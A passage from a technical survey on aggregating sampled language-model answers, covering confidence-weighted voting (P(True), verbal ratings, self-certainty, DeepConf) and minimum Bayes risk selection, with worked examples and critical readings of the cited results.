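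Fitting $T$ also helps with length-normalised likelihoods, because a low $T$ magnifies the small differences between them. With 30 samples per question, weighting votes by the raw likelihoods gained 0.3% over a plain vote, and weighting with a fitted $T$ gained 0.7%.

### Results on reasoning problems

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four datasets: GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and Big-Bench-Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks). They generated 30 samples per question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. The table shows averages over all models and datasets.

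| Score | Plain-vote samples needed to match ten weighted ones | Relative gain in accuracy with ten samples | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.2% | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 0.4% | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 14.6 | 0.8% | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 1.1% | 0.030 | 62.3% |

With P(True), a weighted vote over ten samples matched the accuracy of a plain vote over 18.6, a saving of 46%. The gain in accuracy was much smaller, at 1.1% in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 70.8%. The accuracy of a plain vote rises slowly after the first few samples, so it needs many more samples to achieve even a small improvement. The accuracy gain was largest on MATH (2.0%) and smallest on GSM8K (0.6%).

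P(True) is useful for deciding close votes, and much of its benefit comes from breaking ties. Using it only when a plain vote was tied gained 0.7% with ten samples, compared with 1.1% for the full method. But the scores are too unreliable to replace the vote, since returning the single answer with the highest P(True) was 4.5% worse than a plain vote.

### Telling right from wrong within one question

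The 0-or-1 rating has by far the lowest calibration error in the table, yet it helped least. Calibration error measures how closely confidence matches accuracy across many questions, while a vote only compares answers to the same question.

Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Suppose every answer to an easy question gets a confidence of 0.95 and every answer to a hard one gets 0.05. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and if there are as many easy questions as hard ones, their AUROC is also 0.95. But all samples for a given question have the same weight, so the weighted vote returns the same answer as a plain vote.

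Their alternative measure is within-question discrimination. It takes every pair of samples that answer the same question, one rightly and one wrongly, and finds how often the right one has the higher score:

$$\mathrm{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{i \in R_q^+} \sum_{j \in R_q^-} \mathbb{1}(c_i > c_j)}{\sum_q |R_q^+|\,|R_q^-|},$$

where $R_q^+$ and $R_q^-$ are the right and wrong samples for question $q$. This is AUROC restricted to pairs from the same question. A question with 15 right and 15 wrong samples contributes 225 pairs, and one with 29 right and one wrong contributes only 29, so the measure gives most weight to questions on which the samples are divided. (The formula gives no credit for ties. A rating of 0 or 1 ties so often that its 52.2% must count each tie as half a success.)

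Ranking the four scores by within-question discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by the number of samples they save. With only four scores, a random ordering would match one time in 24, but there is a clear reason for the match. Even P(True), at 62.3%, ranks the incorrect sample above the correct one in more than a third of pairs. Its discrimination ranged from 53.5% for the largest Qwen model on Big-Bench-Hard to 81.4% for a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K, so a developer should measure it on the intended model and task.

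The scores seem to reflect the quality of the reasoning. Two doctoral students read 90 outputs without seeing the scores or the correct answers, and found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the outputs with low relative confidence and 33% of those with high relative confidence. The most common sign was a solution that matched none of the options offered.

### Ratings in words and numbers

Some providers don't return token probabilities, so the only available score is a rating stated by the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested such ratings with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks, using 16 samples per question. A plain vote was right 73.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when each vote counted 3, 2 or 1 times depending on whether the model described itself as "very confident", "moderately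 confident" or "uncertain", and to 78.3% when each vote was weighted by a rating from 0 to 10.

This five-point gain is far larger than the one Taubenfeld and colleagues found for ratings from 0 to 100. It comes from one small model, and Zhang and colleagues present it only as an illustration. The plain vote also used different samples, generated from a prompt without the request for a rating. That may not matter much, because removing the request did not change accuracy in their tests on other models.

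Those tests give a reason for caution, because the correlation between the stated rating and the probability the model gave to its chosen option averaged only 0.135 across 30 open-weight models. Many ratings were also near the top of the scale. If every rating is between 8 and 10, one sample can count at most 1.25 times as much as another, and four samples rated 10 only tie with five rated 8. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings but weakened their link with the model's probabilities.

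### Scoring fewer chains of reasoning

Scoring takes a lot of compute when a separate request has to repeat the question and the whole chain of reasoning, and the model reasons again before giving a rating. *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of these requests. It draws 20 samples and uses an embedding model to turn each chain into a vector that represents its meaning. Among samples with the same final answer, a clustering algorithm groups similar chains. The model rates only the chain nearest the centre of each cluster, and the ratings weight the vote as in CISC.

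The tests covered five models and five multiple-choice datasets. Weighting every sample by its rating was 0 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a plain vote, and 0.6 points on average. The better of the two clustering algorithms was another 0.1 points more accurate on average and made 30% fewer rating requests. The other, k-means, made 35% fewer requests but was 0.1 points less accurate than rating every sample. Its worst result was for Mistral 7B on GPQA, where it averaged 25.7% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for a plain vote.

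Petullo and colleagues report that the method reduces total token use by 47%, but their other figures give a saving of about 28%, because rating accounts for 77% of all tokens and k-means reduces that part by 36%. The saving would be much smaller with the short request that Taubenfeld and colleagues used, because rating then takes only a small share of the tokens.

The paper also leaves it unclear how the votes are counted. The printed softmax normalises over the ratings for one answer at a time, so every answer would total exactly 1 and every vote would be a tie. The program presumably normalises over all the ratings, but it may count each rating once or once for every chain in its cluster. Counting it once for every chain is more likely, because choosing the same number of chains at random from each answer group did far worse than clustering, which is hard to explain if both methods counted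 each rating once. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B was right 77.4% of the time with either clustering algorithm and 54.7% with random choice.

### Summing confidence over semantic clusters

CISC adds up the weights of identical final answers. For free text, *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds up weights within clusters of similar answers instead. The method extracts a short answer from each output and groups the answers whose embeddings are similar. Each output's weight is its confidence. To calculate this, the method measures the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position in the answer, averages these gaps, and multiplies the average by a factor that is larger for longer reasoning. It returns the first answer in the cluster with the highest total confidence.

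In one of their examples, the question is what the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite Rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War are instances of. Three outputs gave some form of "diplomatic initiatives", with confidences of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.09. One gave "international treaty formation" with 0.14, and one gave "historical wars" with 0.81. Assuming the first three form one cluster, a count returns "diplomatic initiatives", with three votes to one for each of the others. Adding up the confidences returns the correct answer, "historical wars", by 0.81 to 0.49.

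With Gemma-7B, summing over clusters was more accurate than returning the single most confident output. Accuracy rose from 15.3% to 21.8% on GSM8K, and the share of SQuAD responses that contained the reference answer rose from 41.9% to 54.6%. Luo and colleagues did not compare this with an unweighted count of the same outputs, so the result shows that agreement between outputs is useful, as Taubenfeld and colleagues also found, but does not show that the confidence weights improve accuracy further.

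The method also chooses the first token of each output by rank instead of sampling at random. It uses the tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 89 for ten outputs, and continues each one greedily. An output that begins with the 89th most likely token gets a vote like any other, so the size of a cluster no longer estimates the probability of its meaning. This way of generating outputs affected mathematics accuracy more than the choice between summing and taking the most confident output. When Luo and colleagues used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21.8% to 9.4%.

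### Choosing among the model's own answers

All the scores so far rate one sample at a time. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, show the model its different answers together. They cluster the samples by meaning, list one answer from each cluster as the options of a multiple-choice question, and add "None of the above". The confidence in each answer is the probability the model gives to that option's letter.

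In the running example, the model would choose between "Paris", "Versailles", "the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles" and "None of the above". However, the clustering is looser than two-way entailment and may group two answers that don't contradict each other. It could therefore merge the two Versailles answers into one option, so the model's probability wouldn't be split between them.

With eight samples besides the answer being scored, AUROC on Natural Questions was 0.82 to 0.85 across seven models, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for semantic entropy and 0.61 to 0.80 for P(True) on its own. Removing the clustering lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.79. These scores are for the greedy answer. Cao and colleagues did not test how often the option with the highest probability is right, and this can't be inferred from AUROC, which mostly compares answers to different questions. Comparing the alternatives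 directly could plausibly make it easier to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The order of the options would need attention, because reversing it lowered AUROC from 0.821 to 0.797 for the largest Gemma model.

### Self-certainty

A program can also obtain a confidence score without a further prompt, by looking at how concentrated the model's probabilities were at each token. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define self-certainty as

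$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\big(V\,p(j \mid x, s_{<i})\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the output and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The score is zero if the model gives every token the same probability and rises as the probabilities become more concentrated. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. Unlike the likelihood, the score at each position doesn't depend on which token the program picked there.

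To combine self-certainty with voting, Kang and colleagues rank the $N$ samples from most to least self-certain and give the sample with rank $r$ a weight of $(N - r + 1)^p$. At $p = 0$ this is a plain vote, and at a large $p$ the top-ranked sample determines the answer. Using ranks avoids the problem of scale because only the order of the scores matters. If we rank the samples by the scores from the running example, the three "Versailles" samples come first and the four "Paris" samples last. At $p = 1$, "Versailles" wins by $10 + 9 + 8 = 27$ to $4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10$. "Paris" wins only if $p$ is below about 0.21.

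The improvements were small. These are percentages of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH:

| Rule | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 58.60 | 63.40 |
| Sum of self-certainty | 59.06 | 63.51 |
| Rank weights, $p = 0.5$ | 59.08 | 63.71 |
| Rank weights, $p = 1.2$ | 58.86 | 64.10 |
| Single most certain sample | 54.63 | 56.70 |
| Highest average self-certainty | 46.92 | 32.94 |

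With 64 samples, the best rule scored 0.7 points higher than a plain vote. At $p = 2$, accuracy fell to 60.02%, below the plain vote, so $p$ needs fitting, as $T$ does. Averaging ignores cluster size, as the mean-likelihood rule does, so it got worse as more samples brought more stray answers. Self-certainty on its own is more useful where no vote is possible. On programming tasks, for example, the most certain sample was correct more often than the greedy one for both models that Kang and colleagues tested.

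### DeepConf

Reasoning models can write many thousands of tokens before answering, and an average over all of them can hide a short passage where the reasoning went wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore measure confidence over parts of a chain, in a method called DeepConf. The confidence at one token is the negative average log-probability of the $k$ most likely tokens:

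$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j).$$

$C_i$ is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the log probabilities of the other tokens are then very negative. The program averages $C_i$ over overlapping windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A chain's score is the average of its lowest 10% of windows, the value of its single lowest window, or the average of $C_i$ over its last 2,048 tokens (tail confidence). The program can use the score as a vote weight and can also discard low-scoring chains before the vote.

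The main test used 512 chains per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two mathematics contests. The weighted vote weights each chain by its average confidence, and the results in the last column use only the 10% of chains with the highest tail confidence.

| Model | Contest | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Weighted vote over the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
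| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting alone changed the result by only −0.1 to +0.4 points across all 14 combinations of model and dataset in the paper. The weights are proportional to confidence and are probably too similar to overturn a vote. Discarding 90% of the chains produced both the large gains and the losses. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the model is confident but wrong. They suggest keeping 90% of the chains as a safer choice. With tail confidence, this changed the result by between −1.0 and +3.2 points.

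Each contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. DeepSeek-8B's gain of 14 points on HMMT amounts to about four problems, and GPT-OSS-120B's loss of four points amounts to about one. Fu and colleagues averaged each figure over 64 runs, but every run used the same problems, so the averages are weak evidence of how well the method would work on other problems.

DeepConf can also stop a chain early when confidence in its current window falls below a threshold, set from 16 complete chains for the same problem. With the threshold at the top 10%, DeepConf used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 chains, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points. Part of the saving comes from a separate rule that stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the total weight, and a plain vote could stop early in the same way.

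The gains may also depend on having many chains. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applied similar scores to 128 chains per question and found that they changed the plain vote only slightly unless the program kept just the top 10% of chains. That leaves about 13 chains to vote, compared with 51 in the original experiment, so chance has more influence on which answer wins.

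## Choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss

Most of the rules so far treat two answers as either the same or different, which is why the two Versailles answers in the running example split the vote. Minimum Bayes risk selection allows for partial agreement. It returns the answer that would be least wrong on average if each sample in turn were the correct one.

### Candidates, evidence and loss

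The rule has three ingredients:

- The candidates are the answers that the system could return, usually the samples themselves.
- The evidence is a set of samples that stand in for the unknown correct answer, usually the same ones.
- The loss $L(a, s)$ measures how bad it would be to return $a$ if $s$ were correct, here from 0 (just as good) to 1 (completely wrong).

The system averages each candidate's loss over the $m$ evidence samples and returns the candidate with the lowest average:

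$$\hat a = \arg\min_{a} R(a), \qquad R(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(a, s_j).$$

$R(a)$ estimates the Bayes risk of answer $a$ from the samples. Many papers use a similarity score instead of a loss and return the candidate with the highest average similarity. If similarity is one minus loss, both methods choose the same answer.

The candidates and the evidence can come from different sources. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) notes that using a few high-quality candidates and a larger set of unbiased evidence samples has worked better in practice than using one set for both. A system could therefore add a low-temperature answer to the candidates and judge it against ten samples drawn at temperature 1.

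### Origins in machine translation

*Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) applied the method, already used in speech recognition, to translation. Kumar and Byrne took a program's 1,000 best English translations of each Chinese sentence and weighted them by the program's probabilities. They then chose the translation closest on average to all the others and called it a consensus translation. For the loss, they used standard measures of translation quality, including BLEU, which compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a human one.

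They also showed that two translations can score the same on one measure and differently on another. Two translations of a sentence about exports from Guangdong both had a BLEU score of 26.4%, although one was a full sentence and the other only a noun phrase. A loss based on grammatical structure gave them error rates of 65.4% and 92.3%, respectively.

Early gains in translation were modest. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding for BLEU* (Ehling and Ney, 2007) reported BLEU gains of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four tasks. Interest returned with neural networks, because their most probable translation can be poor. According to *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), a more thorough search for the most probable output can return empty or repetitive text. Current systems usually draw random samples instead of listing the most probable translations.

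### Voting as a special case

Suppose the loss is 0 when two answers are in the same semantic cluster and 1 otherwise. An answer from cluster $c$ then has a loss of 1 against every sample outside the cluster, so its risk is

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(s_j \notin c) = \frac{m - n_c}{m} = 1 - \frac{n_c}{m}.$$

The risk is lowest for the cluster with the highest count $n_c$, so minimizing risk is the same as choosing the most frequent cluster. That cluster's risk is one minus its share of the samples. In the running example, the risk is 0.6 for "Paris" and 0.7 for each of the other two answers.

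The same argument works for any semantic confidence. If $q_k$ is the confidence of cluster $k$ and the confidences add up to 1, the expected loss of an answer from cluster $c$ is

$$R(c) = \sum_{k \ne c} q_k = 1 - q_c,$$

so the rule returns an answer from the most confident cluster. This covers the likelihood-based measures and the weighted votes. Each of them amounts to minimising an all-or-nothing loss with a different estimate of how probable each meaning is.

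If the loss is 0 only for identical wording, the same derivation gives the most probable wording instead of the most probable meaning. Kumar and Byrne criticised this loss as very harsh because it penalises a good translation as much as a bad one.

### The running example with graded similarity

Suppose the similarity is 0.2 between "Paris" and "Versailles", 0.1 between "Paris" and "the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles", and 0.8 between the two Versailles answers. Each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself.

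| Candidate | Similarity to the 4 "Paris" samples | To the 3 "Versailles" samples | To the 3 "Hall of Mirrors" samples | Average similarity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| "Versailles" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| "the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The system returns "Versailles", although "Paris" has more votes. The three Hall of Mirrors samples each count toward "Versailles" at 80% of full weight, which more than makes up for its having one vote fewer. "Versailles" would win with any similarity above 0.37 between it and the Hall of Mirrors answer, so the result doesn't depend on the similarity being exactly 0.8.

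The choice between the two Versailles answers is less reliable. They have the same number of samples, and their similarity to each other counts equally for both, so "Versailles" wins by 0.04 only because it is more similar to "Paris", the wrong answer.

A loss that depends on direction gives a better reason to choose "Versailles". If the Hall of Mirrors is correct, "Versailles" is still true, so its similarity could be 1. If the samples support only "Versailles", naming the room adds an unsupported detail, so the similarity could be 0.5. "Versailles" then has an average similarity of 0.68, and the Hall of Mirrors answer has 0.49.

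Chance still affects the result. If the model's true probabilities match these shares, "Versailles" leads "Paris" by 0.13 on average, but with ten samples the standard deviation of that lead is 0.24. It takes about 137 samples for the average lead to reach twice its standard deviation, about half as many as a vote needs to separate an answer with probability 0.4 from one with probability 0.3.

### Poor similarity measures

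With other similarity measures, the answer chosen from the same ten samples can be "Paris". The second row of the table uses word overlap, measured by F1, which combines the shares of each answer's words found in the other. "Versailles" is one of six words in the longer answer, so the F1 between the one-word answer "Versailles" and the longer one is 0.29. The third row uses invented figures for a measure of topic similarity, on which "Paris" and "Versailles" could score as close because both are places near the Seine associated with French history.

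| Measure | "Paris" and "Versailles" | "Paris" and Hall of Mirrors | "Versailles" and Hall of Mirrors | Average for "Paris" | Average for "Versailles" | Average for Hall of Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded meaning | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Word overlap | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Topic | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

A generous similarity measure can also favour vague answers. If an eleventh sample said "in France" and had a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others, its average similarity would be 0.73, compared with 0.63 for "Versailles". It would be chosen despite appearing only once, because it is fairly similar to every other sample. The loss therefore has to penalise answers that leave out what the user asked for.

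*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai et al., 2026) measured how far the choice of similarity measure distorts the result in translation. A small model produced 256 candidate German translations of each English sentence. When the rule used COMET, a neural network that rates translations, the COMET score rose by 8.0 points over a baseline without the rule, while BLEU fell by 0.5. When it used BLEURT, another neural measure, the BLEURT score rose by 7.4 and BLEU fell by 1.4.

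They call this metric overfitting, which means that the rule selects translations that exploit quirks of the measure as well as translations that are better. Some of the gains with COMET were real, because four of the other five measures also rose, by 0.5 to 4.9 points. But the score that the rule optimises overstates the improvement, so a fair test needs a measure that the rule does not optimise.

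Soetedjo and colleagues propose removing some of the distortion before averaging. They put all the pairwise similarities in a table, standardise them, and use singular value decomposition to split the table into a sum of simple patterns. They keep only the strongest patterns, which should reflect real agreement, and discard the rest as noise. This improved scores on other measures when the similarity came from a neural network, but worked less well with similarity measures that compare surface text.

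### Noisy-channel selection

BLEU and COMET also depend on which text is the candidate and which is the reference, and the usual rule compares them in only one direction. Sakai and colleagues add the other direction and score each candidate $a$ by

$$\sum_{j}\sqrt{P(s_j \mid a)^{\alpha}\,P(a)^{\beta}\,P(a \mid s_j)^{\gamma}\,P(s_j)^{\delta}}.$$

These are similarity scores scaled to add up to 1, not the model's own probabilities. The two conditional terms measure similarity between the candidate and the evidence sample in each direction, and the other two measure how similar each of them is to the whole set. Each term has an exponent that controls its weight.

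They took 256 samples per sentence and tried nine values for each exponent, 6,561 combinations in all. The combination that worked best for English-German translation on a 2022 test set improved the score on the 2023 set only very slightly, from 50.05 to 50.18 on chrF, a measure of shared character sequences. More usefully, they found that the effect of each exponent depended mainly on the similarity measure and hardly at all on whether the task was translation, summarisation or image captioning.

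The square root can change the ranking because the program takes the root of each score before adding. A candidate with scores of 0.5 and 0 beats one with 0.2 and 0.2 when the program adds the scores, but loses by 0.71 to 0.89 when it adds their square roots. The paper says that the root doesn't affect the ranking, and on that basis equates the ordinary rule with exponents of 0, 0, 1 and 1.

### Building an answer from the samples

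The best answer may not be among the samples. If five sampled estimates of a quantity are 3, 3, 7, 8 and 9, the most frequent answer is 3. The median, 7, minimises the average absolute error, and the mean, 6, minimises the average squared error, although it is not one of the samples.

In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) extend this idea to other kinds of answer. They convert each sample from text into a structure that suits the task, choose a loss for that structure, and calculate the structure with the lowest expected loss.

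| Form of the answer | Loss | Best answer | Its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several classes | 0 if the classes match, otherwise 1 | The most frequent class | One minus its share |
| A set | Hamming loss: the number of members found in only one of the two sets | Every member found in at least half the samples | The sum, over all members, of the smaller of the shares with and without that member |
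| A graph of relations, such as "Paris – is the capital of – France" | The number of relations found in only one graph | Every relation found in at least half the samples | As for sets |
| An embedding | One minus the cosine similarity | The average vector, scaled to length 1 | One minus the length of the unscaled average |
| Probabilities for several outcomes | Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions | The average of the stated probabilities | The entropy of the average minus the average entropy |

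The majority rule for sets follows from the fact that each member adds to the loss separately. If member $i$ appears in a share $p_i$ of the samples, the risk of returning set $A$ is

$$R(A) = \sum_{i \in A}(1 - p_i) + \sum_{i \notin A} p_i.$$

Including a member adds $1 - p_i$ to the expected loss and leaving it out adds $p_i$, so including it is at least as good whenever $p_i$ is one half or more.

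Suppose a model is asked which oceans border the United States, and three samples answer {Pacific, Atlantic}, {Pacific, Arctic} and {Atlantic, Arctic}. Each ocean appears in two of the three samples, so the rule returns all three oceans. This answer is correct because Alaska has an Arctic coast, although no sample contained the full set. Its risk is 1, compared with 1.33 for each sample.

The same rule solves the running example if the system splits each answer into claims. "At Versailles" appears in six of the ten samples, "in Paris" in four and "in the Hall of Mirrors" in three. Only the first appears in at least half of the samples, so the system returns "Versailles". This method needs a program that can detect that the Hall of Mirrors answer contains the claim about Versailles, but it doesn't need merged clusters or similarity scores.

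If no member reaches one half, the best set is empty. In an example from Tomov and colleagues, three samples each answer the ocean question with a different ocean, {Pacific}, {Atlantic} and {Indian}. The empty set has a risk of 1 and each sample has a risk of 1.33, so the system returns the empty set and in effect declines to answer.

This assumes that a missing member and a wrong one are equally bad. If leaving out a correct member is $k$ times as bad as including a wrong one, the same calculation gives a threshold of $1/(1+k)$. With $k = 3$, the system includes any member found in at least a quarter of the samples, so it would return all three oceans, including the Indian.

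### Comparison with 20 samples

Tomov and colleagues drew 20 samples per question from each of four models at the models' default settings. On TriviaQA, where each question has one answer, the choice of rule made almost no difference. With Gemma-3-4B, the share of wrong answers was 0.632 with greedy decoding, 0.629 with self-consistency and 0.632 with the lowest-risk rule. For each of the other three models, the shares for these rules differed by at most 0.005.

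Here, the lowest-risk rule is a vote over semantic clusters, so it could differ from self-consistency only in how it grouped the answers. Even a single random sample from Gemma-3-4B had an error of 0.638, so any vote had little room to improve the result. On mathematics problems, however, voting beat greedy decoding by several points.

The differences were larger on MAQA, a set of questions that each have several right answers. The table shows the Hamming loss divided by the number of right answers, so lower is better.

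| Model | Greedy | Beam search | Most frequent set | Best sample | Constructed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.927 | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.838 | 0.729 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.714 | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.045 | 0.953 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.623 | 0.581 | 0.563 | 0.551 | 0.525 |

The constructed set had the lowest loss for every model. For Gemma-3-4B, picking the best sample gave a loss 0.089 lower than greedy decoding, and constructing a set lowered it by another 0.109. The gains were smaller for Qwen-2.5-72B, a much larger model, whose loss fell from 0.554 with beam search to 0.495 with the best sample and 0.477 with the constructed set.

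An empty answer always scores 1 on this scale, because it misses every right member and adds no wrong ones. Greedy decoding with Qwen3-4B scored 1.045, which is worse than returning an empty answer to every question. Part of the gain from the constructed sets probably comes from leaving out doubtful members. F1, which gives an empty answer 0, improved much less. Compared with beam search, it rose from 0.548 to 0.576 for Gemma-3-4B and by at most 0.003 for the other three models in the table.

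The gains appear when the samples disagree. If all 20 samples contain the same set, every rule returns that set. If they differ, each sample is likely to include guesses that few others share, and returning a single sample would include those guesses. The majority rule keeps the members that most samples share and drops the rest. Tomov and colleagues plotted the improvement against the entropy of the samples and found the largest gain at high entropy.

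### Constructed answers and readable text

A constructed answer is most useful when a program needs the structure itself, such as a list or a number. When the user needs ordinary text, some of the benefit can disappear. For Finnish-English translation with Gemma-3-4B, averaging the embeddings gave a cosine distance of 0.124 from the reference translation, compared with 0.131 for greedy decoding. But no method turns an average embedding back into a sentence, so Tomov and colleagues computed the COMET score on the sample nearest to the average and got 0.848, the same as with beam search.

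For summaries, one method extracted a graph of relations from each sample and kept the relations found in at least half of the samples. This reduced Gemma-3-4B's loss from 2.097 with greedy decoding to 1.603. The text made by joining these relations with full stops also scored higher on a test of factual consistency (0.876 against 0.828), though F1 fell slightly, from 0.229 to 0.224.

The losses for summaries use the same scale as those for sets, so an empty summary would have a loss of 1, lower than that of every method tested. The rule doesn't return an empty summary because it can only compare samples with one another. The models' summaries share many relations that are missing from the reference summary, and the majority rule keeps all of these.

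### Bayes risk as an uncertainty score

The risk of the returned answer also measures uncertainty. With an all-or-nothing loss, it is one minus the top cluster's share. With a graded loss, it also depends on how far apart the answers are, which semantic entropy ignores. If half the samples date an event to 1998 and half to 1999, the entropy is $\ln 2$. Changing the 1999 answers to 1850 leaves the entropy at $\ln 2$, but with absolute error as the loss, the lowest risk rises from half a year to 74 years.

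In the running example, the semantic entropy is close to its maximum, but the graded risk of "Versailles" is only 0.38, because six samples nearly agree. The corresponding similarity of 0.62 is an expected degree of agreement, not a probability of being right, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy.

Tomov and colleagues show that the lowest risk is a lower bound on another quantity. If $a^*$ is the correct answer, then

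$$\min_a R(a) \le R(a^*) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(a^*, s_j),$$

because no answer can have a lower risk than the minimum. If the loss is symmetric, the right-hand side is the average loss of the samples against the correct answer. A high minimum risk therefore means that the samples are poor on average, although the returned answer may still be right.

A low risk doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since samples that agree on a false answer have a risk near zero. The bound also applies only to the minimum risk over all possible answers, not just over the samples. In the example with three oceans, the correct set has a risk of 1 but the best sample has a risk of 1.33, so the best sample's risk isn't a lower bound.

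Tomov and colleagues tested the score with the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves as a system discards its most uncertain answers. The ratio is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. The figures below are averages over the four models.

| Task | Quality measure | Semantic entropy | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Exact match | 0.57 | 0.60 |
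| Questions with several answers | Hamming loss | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Translation | COMET | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Summaries | Factual consistency | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Probabilities for several answers | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The risk has a clear advantage where answers can be partly right. On TriviaQA, the entropy of the cluster shares did as well as the risk, at 0.60, and CoCoA, which scores one particular answer, reached 0.55. With Qwen-2.5-72B, the risk no longer beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.475 against 0.480) and beat it only slightly on translation (0.255 against 0.244).

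The paper reports identical rejection ratios for the constructed answers and the beam-search answers. Different answers should give different ratios, so one set is probably a copy of the other, and it is unclear which answers the ratios describe.

### Guarantees for large numbers of samples

Ichihara and colleagues calculated how quickly the rule approaches the best possible choice. They define regret as the difference in expected similarity between the best possible answer and the returned one, where both expectations are over answers that people would give. If similarity is the inner product of two embeddings with $d$ dimensions, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

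$$\text{regret} \le 3\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{36}{n}\sqrt{d \ln d} + 2W,$$

where $n$ is the number of samples. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's answers: the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into the other.

Once $n$ is large, the first term dominates the sampling error, so halving that error takes four times as many samples. The last term doesn't depend on $n$, so more samples can't correct for a model whose answers differ from people's. An error in the similarity measure adds another term that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

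The bound isn't useful at ordinary sample sizes because it is above 1, and regret can't exceed 1 when similarity lies between 0 and 1. For embeddings with 768 dimensions and $\delta = 0.1$, the first two terms fall below 1 only at about 2,800 samples. Even with four dimensions, as in Ichihara and colleagues' simulations, this takes about 140 samples. The guarantee also doesn't cover COMET, which isn't an inner product of embeddings.

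They also derive a bound for returning the most probable output. Its first term is twice as large, which they suggest may help explain why minimum Bayes risk selection often works better. But this bound limits the loss of probability rather than the loss of similarity, and neither bound is known to be tight, so comparing them doesn't show which rule converges faster.

### Uncertainty in the model's weights

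More samples from one model can't correct that model's own errors, but samples from other models might. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, start from the fact that training data don't fully determine a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many sets of weights would fit the data about equally well. They average over several sets $\theta$, so that the evidence comes from

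$$\bar p(s \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[p_\theta(s \mid x)\big]$$

instead of from a single model. In practice, the program pools samples from several models and applies the usual rule to the pool.

A Gemma-2B model fine-tuned to translate English to German scored 19.7 BLEU with one set of weights, 20.9 with four sets drawn from a distribution learned in a single training run, and 21.2 with four separate training runs. All three used the same number of comparisons. The gains were larger when the models' outputs differed more from one another.

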